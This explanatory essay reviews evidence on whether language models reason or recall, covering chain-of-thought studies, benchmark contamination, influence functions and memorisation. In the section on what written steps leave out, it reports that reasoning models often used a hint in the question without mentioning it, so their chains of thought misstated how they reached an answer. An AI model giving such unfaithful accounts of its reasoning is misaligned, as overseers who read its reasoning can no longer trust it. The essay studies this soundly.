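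A model working on an open problem can still use everything else that mathematicians have written. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a stricter experiment, the "AlphaZero Test", proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. A theorem prover would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep statement in number theory proved in the 1970s, starting from its elementary statement and without outside data or theory. Success would rule out borrowing almost entirely, but failure would be less informative because the human proof also depended on decades of earlier theory.

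### Fields without a proof checker

The new proofs contradict the strong parrot hypothesis, under which a model could solve unpublished problems only by luck. They are harder to use against Kambhampati's theory of approximate retrieval, which predicts success in mathematics because developers can check answers there automatically. How far the same ability extends to subjects without automatic checking is still an open question.

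First Proof is somewhat encouraging because human referees, not a proof checker, judged ordinary written proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five problems in June. But mathematical prose is close to the material that models can be trained on with a checker, so this is only a small step away from checkable work.

Checking also filters out failures. In the official FrontierMath Erdős run, 66 of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts did not count as successes, and nobody could have mistaken an incomplete proof for a finished one. Without a checker, a reader has to find the mistakes. The referees in June often found that a solution covered routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest one, or cited a paper that did not contain the claimed result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 5 depended on such a citation, and the referees thought a non-specialist would have had trouble spotting the error.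 Readers could easily accept a legal or historical argument with the same fault.

Mathematics also differs from most subjects in that, once the definitions are clear, a proof needs no facts about particular people or events. Doctors and historians, for example, often need such facts and cannot get them by reasoning alone. These tests also mostly supply a precise question, while much of the work in mathematics and other fields is deciding what to ask.

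Researchers in other fields could borrow First Proof's method by asking a model to predict results they have obtained but not yet published, such as the outcome of a laboratory experiment. A single correct prediction would be much weaker evidence than a correct proof, since a model could get the outcome right for the wrong reasons. The researchers would need to collect many predictions and compare them with those of specialists who had read the same literature.

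## Whether written reasoning steps show how an answer was reached

A referee can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Most subjects have no proof to check, so a reader who wants to know whether a model reasoned may turn to its chain of thought, which often reads like a person working through a problem. Whether this text is evidence of reasoning depends on whether writing steps makes answers more accurate, whether the answer depends on the steps, and whether the steps accurately describe how the model reached the answer.

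Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "20 × 24 = 480; 3 × 24 = 72; 480 − 72 = 408". If it gets more products right when it writes such steps, writing them helps. If someone changes 72 to 62 and the model then answers 418, the answer depends on that step. But if the model had recalled 408 first and then added a matching calculation, the steps would give a false account of how it reached the answer.

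Researchers largely agree that writing out reasoning steps helps language models. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are more accurate, but that the reasoning they write may not match what happens inside them and that much of it can be removed.

### Training on the wrong steps

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), from Kambhampati's group, tested whether the content of the steps matters by training some models on steps that belonged to other problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, they trained networks of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the training text listed the moves of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether a model's own steps were a correct search. For a second set of models, they paired each maze and its correct path with the search from a different maze.

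A model trained without written steps solved 10.0% of new mazes, and one trained on correct searches solved 79.9%. A model trained on swapped searches solved 83.3%, even though it never wrote a valid search. On mazes with randomly scattered walls, the model trained on correct searches solved 56.2% and the one trained on swapped searches solved 89.1%.

Rewarding correct paths did not make the searches more accurate either. After this further training, the model that had learned from correct searches solved 89.1% of the scattered-wall mazes, up from 56.2%. But the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

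The swapped steps clearly helped, since accuracy was far higher with them than with no steps. They still had the form of a maze search, and writing them let the network do more computation before it answered. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, describes a similar result in question answering, where models trained on incorrect steps gave better final answers than models trained on correct ones.

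*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Kambhampati co-wrote, found that content matters a great deal on harder problems. It used computer-generated word problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees living there and the number of organs each manatee has. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. The table gives their accuracy. A program that always answered zero would score about 15%.

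| Steps in the training text | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Correct, with the first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Correct, with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

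Here, steps from other problems were slightly worse than no steps. The 81.7% mostly reflects short problems that a model can solve without writing anything useful. On long problems, only relevant steps helped, but they did not have to be fully readable. Scrambling the opening sentences into fragments barely hurt the model's performance. It is unclear why irrelevant steps helped so much with mazes but not at all with these problems.

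Even the model trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid solutions. Among its correct answers, the share with invalid steps rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Just over half of those invalid solutions had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing them with the problem.

The check was strict enough to reject a whole solution if two quantities both equalled 21 and the model added the wrong one, even though the total was still right. The 31.6% therefore measures how often the written derivation was flawed, not how often the model failed to reason.

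Some signs of good reasoning can also come from the style of the training text. Models trained on these problems usually write only the steps that a question needs, which earlier researchers took as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues retrained a model on solutions that worked out every quantity, needed or not. On problems with 15 operations, 40% of its solutions had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% of the original model's.

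### Dots in place of words

If written reasoning helps partly by giving a model extra computation, meaningless text might help too. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a 34-million-parameter model. In their main task, the model had to decide whether a list contained three numbers whose digits summed to a multiple of 10 in every position. The numbers 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

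With 12 entries in the list, the model scored 66% when it answered immediately, which was close to chance, and 100% when it first produced a row of dots. It learned to use the dots from training data in which half the examples contained written steps that split the task into independent sums of pairs. When it trained on dots alone, they gave no benefit. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from dots either.

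Newer models can benefit from meaningless filler text without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered competition mathematics questions without written reasoning, and adding a count ("1 2 3 …") before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains on small systems of equations, from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model did not yet have the question to work on.

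The values in those equations came from the question, so the model could not have recalled them. Brauer and colleagues also copied the network's internal state at the dots from one problem into another. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the answer to the other problem. The network was therefore using the dots for a calculation that none of its text described.

Dots cannot replace every chain of thought. They let a network do more calculations in parallel, but a dot does not record an intermediate result, such as a written "72", for the next pass to use. Pfau and colleagues therefore did not expect dots to help with problems that need a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, such as tracking the order of objects through many swaps.

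### Changing one step at a time

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a particular step by altering that step. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and Berkeley did this with models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters. They stopped the chain of thought after a step, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability of the answer the model had given after its full chain. Then they slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured the probability again.

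They made this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second comparison can detect a step that would be enough to lead to the answer even though the earlier steps make it unnecessary. The score for a step is

score = ½(|*a* − *a′*| + |*b* − *b′*|)

where *a* and *a′* are the probabilities with the original and altered step after intact earlier steps, and *b* and *b′* are the same probabilities after altered ones. If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, its score is 0.16.

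Zhao and colleagues called a step "decorative" if its score was at most 0.005. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's were decorative. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed.

So only a minority of steps matter in some models, but the answer does depend on them. A low score is also weaker evidence against reasoning than the word "decorative" suggests. Checking a correct sum leaves the answer unchanged, and a model that detects an altered number and doesn't use it is reasoning well, yet both would produce low scores. Zhao and colleagues did find worse cases, in which a model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on an altered earlier step. They describe their score as an approximate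 probe, not a complete account of what caused an answer.

### Cutting the steps short

In a truncation test, researchers let a model write its full chain of thought, keep only the beginning, and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is correct after a few steps, the remaining steps may have been unnecessary. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applied this test in 11 languages to 250 school mathematics problems and to much harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its main models were three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

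With no steps at all, the largest of these models solved about 20% of the school problems in English, French and Chinese. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers restored more of the chain. They also checked whether the correct answer already appeared in the part they had kept, since the model could then simply copy it. Their "latent reasoning score" is

score = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*

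where *r* is the share of the steps they kept, *a*(*r*) is the accuracy, and *g*(*r*) is the share of correct answers that the kept text already contained. The table gives English results for three models built on the same base.

| Model | School problems: average accuracy over all cuts | School problems: latent score | AIME: average accuracy over all cuts | AIME: latent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
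| Qwen2.5-32B, not trained for long reasoning | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Nemotron-32B | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

Nemotron scored low because it often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then kept going. Most of the later text therefore could not have been needed to find the answer.

The latent score probably overstates how much reasoning is hidden. Once a model working out 17 × 24 has written that 20 × 24 is 480 and 3 × 24 is 72, only one subtraction remains, but the score counts a correct answer at that point as hidden reasoning because "408" has not appeared. Answers given with no steps are better evidence of hidden reasoning, provided the model did not remember them.

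To test for memorisation, the researchers took the school problems that a model had solved without steps in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each so that the old answer should no longer be right. R1-Qwen-32B still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems without steps, and to 20% when it could write new steps. These percentages are upper limits on memorisation, because the old answer was still correct for around 10% of the edited problems. The researchers also reworded the original problems without changing their meaning, and the model solved 81% without steps and 99% with steps.

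They conclude that the models recalled some answers from memory but mostly worked out solutions. That is plausible, but the number test measured only how often a model repeated the old answer, not how often it found the new one. A model that replaced the old answer with a wrong guess would do just as well. The rewording test is more convincing because the model had to give the right answer, although it could still have recognised a familiar problem in new words. Some failures were also likely by chance, since a problem was included even if the model had solved it only once in ten attempts.

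Early answers were almost absent on AIME, which supports a common reply to studies of unnecessary steps, that steps a model can skip on an easy problem may be essential on a hard one. The results from Puduppully and colleagues' longest problems also support this reply. Findings from school arithmetic therefore don't establish that a model's written steps play no part in reaching its answer when it attempts research mathematics.

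### What the steps leave out

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit something important. Brauer and colleagues summarise experiments in which researchers put a hint in the question and identified cases where the model relied on it. In some settings, reasoning models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of these cases, though in others they did so much more often. When a chain omitted the hint, a reader would have seen only a solution to the problem.

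Ordinary training does little to ensure that a model's written steps show how it reached its answer. Puduppully and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers rewarded correct answers and the right format, but did not directly consider the content of the steps. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages truthful chains of thought.

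But the rest of a reasoning chain can be true even if it leaves out a hint. Nwadike and colleagues cite work arguing that the hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as untruthful, since a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even if the model never mentions it. People also leave out much of what influenced them when they explain a decision.

Brauer and colleagues found some direct evidence that written steps can match the model's computation. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its work on the equations, each intermediate value became readable inside the network just before the model wrote it. When dots took the place of the written work, the values were spread across the dots. These results suggest that the model was calculating as it wrote, at least on problems with a simple, fixed series of steps.

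The studies also differ in how far they apply to current products. The maze, word-problem and dot experiments mostly used very small networks trained on a single kind of task, and the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative results from smaller models may not carry over to the latest ones. But Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results after training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on their mazes. The evidence for decorative steps and hidden computation is harder to dismiss because some of it comes from tests on some of the largest open models.

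Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval, in which the steps work like mumbling to jog the memory, fits the results from the swapped mazes well. It fits those from the long word problems less well, because there the model needed steps about the problem at hand. An invalid chain of thought is not by itself evidence for retrieval over reasoning, because the model may have reasoned without writing it down.

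### Judging the process as well as the answer

Nwadike and colleagues argue in their guide that researchers should judge a model's steps as well as its answers, even though the steps are imperfect evidence. They define reasoning as a search in which each result helps determine the next step and when to stop. A correct answer alone is not evidence of such a search, and it does little to help a developer find out why the model fails on other problems.

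They want researchers to measure whether a chain of thought is "faithful", meaning that it reflects the information the model relied on, and whether it is "valid", meaning that its steps are correct and consistent with one another. A model could faithfully record a bad argument, or write a valid proof that had nothing to do with how it found the answer.

The guide sorts claims about reasoning by the strength of their evidence. At level 0, researchers report only whether answers are correct. At level 1, they also publish the steps but do not test them. At level 2, they check the steps, preferably with a program, and report two figures. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps in a solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. If one ten-step solution has no errors and another has one wrong step, the step validity rate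 is 95% and the verified solution rate is 50%.

Because a valid chain of reasoning may still be unconnected to the answer, Nwadike and colleagues also recommend changing important steps and counting how often the answer changes as it should. To show whether a model uses more steps on harder problems, they recommend measuring accuracy under different limits on the number of steps or tokens.

According to the guide, test designers should support these measurements by supplying a program that generates new problems, a checker for the steps, and a standard format for writing the steps down. They should also require researchers to report limits on length and any tools the model could use. New problems matter because a model can recall a valid solution as easily as a correct answer, so checking its steps on a well-known problem does not show that it didn't recall them.

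A low validity score can also mislead, because invalid steps may still help a model reach the right answer. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on lightly scrambled steps never wrote a valid solution, so its verified solution rate would be zero. Yet it solved 98.5% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for a model without steps.

Nwadike and colleagues prefer written steps to internal evidence partly because companies rarely let outsiders inspect their models' internals. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought either. Outside researchers can apply the guide's tests fully to open models, but they need special access for most commercial ones. The evaluator METR had such access when it studied the raw reasoning of OpenAI's agents in 2026.

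## Evidence from training data

Training data can show whether a model had an answer to recall, even if the model's written steps don't show how it reached its answer. Researchers search the data for the answer, estimate which documents influenced the model's response, or train a model on data they have chosen. Most of this work uses open models because few developers publish their training data.

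### Searching for the answer

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all of that text. For OLMo 2 32B, the text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool's index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each token of the answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them, usually within about five seconds.

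In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition. The tool found one line of the solution verbatim in the post-training data. That line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have copied it, but would have written the same thing if it had worked out this standard calculation itself. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

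*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that models must see a passage many times before they can repeat it word for word, and that many apparent exceptions follow a common template. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted how often they completed the rest exactly. When the training data was large and free of duplicates, the models completed unseen passages about as often as passages they had been trained on, so even an exact match can come from good prediction rather than recall.

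Searches are more useful for checking whether test questions have leaked. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text and searched it for questions from 24 tests. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occurred in a collection. The table gives the share of questions that were dirty in a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022 and in a single web crawl from January 2025.

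| Test | Subject | Pages up to 2022 | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0% | 10.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 0% | 0% |

The older tests have lower rates in the crawl partly because it covers much less of the web's history. For AIME, 10% is three questions out of 30. In the January 2025 crawl, 58% of dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the test's own format, and 30% appeared with no answer.

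### Paraphrases that a search misses

A search for exact strings can confirm that a test question leaked into the training data, but it can't rule out a leak. If a test asks for a program that flattens a nested list, the training data may contain a program that does the same thing with different variable names and comments. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first when someone had renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that also accepts similar words, and lists 36 test questions that exact matching had missed.

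In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for text that matched benchmark problems in meaning. They converted 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates in different words. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The most effective standard filter they tried, which OpenAI had used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

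These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. A training item counted if it posed a more general problem or supplied the key idea for solving the test problem, so a lesson on the right algorithm could qualify. Each test problem also had up to 500 candidates, so if the judge wrongly accepted 1% of them, nearly every problem would seem to have a duplicate. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

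Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and rose equally on the other half, even though the model had never seen rewritten versions of those questions. Training on texts that were merely similar to the questions made almost no difference. When duplicates made up a more realistic share of the training examples, about 4 in 10,000 for each question, models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unseen half than models trained without duplicates.

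The models can't have improved on unseen questions by recalling the answers. They probably learned what this type of question requires, which is closer to filling in a template. Their accuracy mostly did not improve on a second test about mysteries, although Olmo 3 scored so close to random guessing there that its result is weak evidence. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises carried over further, raising accuracy on a different programming test from 55% to 67%.

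A failed search is better evidence when a paraphrase would not help the model much, as with the invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. The researchers searched for phrases, measured how much of each answer's opening occurred in their text collections, and checked whether the tokens that usually came next there would continue the answer correctly.

Another approach measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning from its training data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) does this for correct answers only, because nonsense would also count as new. Post-training on instructions made correct answers more novel. The measure includes phrasing and structure, though, so a familiar method explained in an unusual way can score as novel.

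### Slot guessing

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, but they can hide part of a test question and ask the model to fill it in, a method called slot guessing. If the model reproduces a hidden wrong answer option exactly, that suggests it saw the question in training, because the question writer could usually have chosen many other wrong answers.

Reddy and Karmakar tried this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026) on 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, they hid a wrong option, told the model which option was correct and asked for the missing text. In the other, they hid a long word in the question. They flagged a question if the model's option had at least 50% overlap with the original or if the model gave the hidden word exactly.

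By this standard, Reddy and Karmakar flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions. A web search flagged only 13.8%. It counted a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They conclude that models have memorised most of the questions, and that web searches miss much of the contamination.

The 72.5% figure is probably far too high, because a person who has never seen the sentence "Plants make food from sunlight by photosynthesis" could still guess its last word. The models recovered the hidden word 47% of the time but the exact wording of the hidden option only 14% of the time. The lower figure is better evidence of memorisation, although some options are also easy to guess, such as a number missing from the series 10, 20, 30, 40. Reddy and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing, but a fairer comparison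 would use newly written questions to show how often a model can fill the gap in a question it has not seen.

DeepSeek-R1 never gave a hidden word or option exactly, yet it passed the half-overlap test for 77% of the options. A scoring fault seems a more likely explanation than Reddy and Karmakar's suggestion that the model stores the meaning of questions without their wording. If the program graded the model's whole chain of thought, for example, the text would contain many of the right words but never match exactly. R1 also scored only 29% on their unaltered MMLU questions, while DeepSeek reported about 91% for it on the full test.

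The study also estimates that contamination added between 3.0 and 5.4 percentage points to accuracy, depending on the category. Reddy and Karmakar calculated this gain, rather than measuring it, by multiplying each category's accuracy by its web contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4. They measured the effect of rewording questions to refer to their subjects indirectly, but the average drop in accuracy is 7.0 points in their results by model and 11.5 points in their results by subject.

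### Influence functions

Retraining a model without each of millions of documents in turn is impractical. Influence functions instead estimate what would happen if a document counted slightly more in training. For a document *x*,

influence(*x*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *θ*)

*θ* is the model's parameters, and *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its answer. *L* is the model's prediction error on the document. ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each parameter, and *H* measures how strongly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. A document gets a high score if more training on it would make the answer more probable.

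Suppose a model had only one parameter, with ∇*L* = −3, *H* = 6 and ∇*f* = 2. Extra training on the document would push the parameter up at a rate of 3/6 = 0.5, so the answer's log-probability would rise at a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the document's influence. For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to calculate, so researchers use an approximation.

Ruis and colleagues used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions were simple and involved evaluating an expression such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

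| Finding | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding a slope in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents in the sample that contained an intermediate result, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but did not rank in the top 500. They also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Several of these controls were mostly not influenced by the documents that the mathematical questions had in common, so the resemblance between questions does not explain that overlap. Some of the overlap did seem to come from how the models laid out their steps.

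In the larger model, the most influential documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. This result does not fit the simple view that models recall facts from a few documents and reason from many. It may be noise, but Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model might need to see a fact in many documents before it remembers it.

The main limitation is that the sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so it could have missed rare documents with worked answers that the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially as the documents that ranked highly were clearly relevant. They also left out the post-training data and treated attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, as fixed. To check the method, they removed influential documents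 from another model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, but this does not confirm the scores for pretraining.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) later applied influence functions to fine-tuning data. It reports that math examples improved code reasoning and code examples improved math reasoning, with difficult math and easy code examples helping most. This also suggests that models learn something more general than answers, but it does not replicate the pretraining result because it examines fine-tuning.

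### Measuring memory in bits

Researchers who choose the training data can remove everything except what they want to study, as Morris and colleagues did with their random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, identifying that token takes only 2 more bits, and the model has stored the other 9. For *N* strings of *S* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*,

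stored bits = *N* × *S* × log₂ *V* − bits still needed with the model's help

The limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Representing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

Other experiments give lower figures. Li compares the result of 3.6 bits per parameter with an estimate of about 2 bits from experiments with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for small models that had to memorise random labels. Capacity therefore seems to depend on the model and on what it stores. If large models can store less than 3.6 bits per parameter, the conclusion that they can't keep all of their training text becomes stronger.

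With ordinary text, it is hard to separate memory from skill at predicting language. Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. They counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model predicted it better than the reference model did.

An artificial grammar makes it easier to separate memorisation from generalisation. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes strings that follow a known grammar, so the researchers could calculate the best score possible from knowledge of the grammar alone. That score was −14.51 bits, where 0 is the score of a model that knows nothing and lower is better. If scores on seen and unseen strings both approach −14.51, the model is learning the grammar. If scores on seen strings fall below it, the model must have memorised something about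 those strings. Nobody can calculate this limit for English because there is no complete description of how people produce it.

### The "mirage" study

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used controlled training to test whether models can reason in ways their training did not cover. They trained models on puzzles about strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in turn, writing the result of the first as a chain of thought.

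When tested on the same combinations as in training, the models got everything right. The table gives their results on three new combinations.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace twice; replace then move; move then replace | Move twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Move twice; replace then move; move then replace | Replace twice | 100% | 0.01% |
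| Replace then move | Move then replace | 0% | 100% |

In the last case, the models applied the operations in the order they had learned and wrote the wrong intermediate step. Their answers were correct only because APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order. In the first two cases, the models had trained on both operations but could not apply one of them twice.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning in a chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their results show that a model can write correct steps without having learned operations that it can combine freely. But these models were trained on only three of the four possible combinations and no other text, which gave them little pressure to learn a general rule. Adding a small share of the missing combination to the training data, around 0.015%, was enough for them to learn it quickly. The models also scored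 0% when a test included an operation that was absent from training, which is unsurprising because the training data contained no information about what it did.

The study also gives a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks with more examples

where *B* is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems. This sets a maximum on the error, so it allows a model to do worse as Δ grows but does not require it to. A model that had truly learned to add would make no errors on larger numbers, however high the bound.

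### The reversal curse

Controlled training also showed that recall can depend on the order in which a fact was stated. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained existing models on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". If the training sentences put the description first, GPT-3 could name the person from the description 97% of the time. If they put the name first, it almost never could, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

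The problem is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Web pages usually state such facts from celebrity to parent.

Training a model on "A is B" does little to help it retrieve "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. Models easily deduce "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, although people sometimes cite the curse as proof that they can't make even this simple deduction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues found the same pattern with influence functions in 2023, when a document's influence fell to almost nothing after they reversed the order of its key phrases. The curse therefore helps explain how a model can store a fact and still fail a question about it.

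### Memorisers that seem to learn categories

Some researchers look for evidence of reasoning in the order in which a model learns. In a 2026 study, Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning followed GPT-2 through training and recorded which words it predicted after various verbs. It began to distinguish verbs such as "give" and "sell" from verbs such as "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within each group. A simple word-counting program made these distinctions in the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstract categories first.

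Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that a learner with no categories can produce the same order. They simulated learners that kept a separate record for each verb and shared nothing between verbs. After *n* observations of a verb, the learner's estimate of the probability that word *t* follows it is

(number of times *t* has followed the verb + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*)

where *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary and *k* controls how cautious the learner is. Take a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a word that has followed the verb once in ten observations. With *k* = 0.01, its estimated probability is about 5%, compared with 0.05% for a word that has not appeared. With *k* = 1, the two figures are about 0.2% and 0.1%, so a single observation has little effect.

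The less cautious learners, with *k* at 0.1 or below, seemed to learn individual verbs first in about 99% of simulations. With *k* = 1, they seemed to learn the categories first in 70% and the individual verbs first in 17%. The rest were ties or showed no clear result.

The reversal comes from how Jian and Manning defined the two events. A category counts as learned once verbs are reliably more similar to verbs in their own group than to other verbs, even if all the differences are tiny. Individual verbs count as learned only when the differences between them exceed a fixed size. A cautious learner's estimates move away from uniformity slowly, so the estimates meet the first condition long before the second.

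Houghton and Kapatsinski used artificial data with only two groups of verbs, and they do not claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser. They also doubt that a neural network stores categories separately from words, because part of learning how people use "give" is learning what it shares with "sell". A new verb would be a better test than the order of learning. A model that sees an invented verb used once the way people use "give" could extend other uses of "give" to it, but the simulated memorisers could not, because they learn nothing about one verb from another.

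### From small models to large ones

Researchers can rarely afford to train a large model just for an experiment, so most controlled results come from small ones. Morris and colleagues used small models to derive a formula for how accurately an outsider could tell whether a passage was in a model's training data, then tested it on larger ones by training versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the results were within 0.03 of the formula's predictions of 0.55 and 0.95, but were 0.66 and 0.71 when it predicted 0.75. For current models, which train on far more text per parameter, the formula predicts that detecting an average passage this way is impossible. A test question copied across hundreds of websites may still be detectable, because it appears far more often than an average passage.

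Larger models may also use their training data more abstractly. Grosse and colleagues found that the documents with the most influence on small models often shared words with the question, while those with the most influence on larger models were more often related to it in theme or method. In the Cohere models, the contrast between factual and mathematical questions was greater in the 35-billion-parameter model. Researchers who study small models could therefore overestimate how much large ones depend on close matches.

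Some failures persist as models grow. Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse at every size they tested, up to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters and report a similar pattern after fine-tuning existing models with up to 14 billion. But commercial models differ from Zhao and colleagues' letter-puzzle models in training data as well as size. Their training text includes the same operations in countless combinations, which favors learning them as separate, reusable steps. Adding many more operations to the letter puzzles, while holding back some combinations for the test, would show whether more varied training data removes the failure without a larger model.

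## Evidence from inside the network

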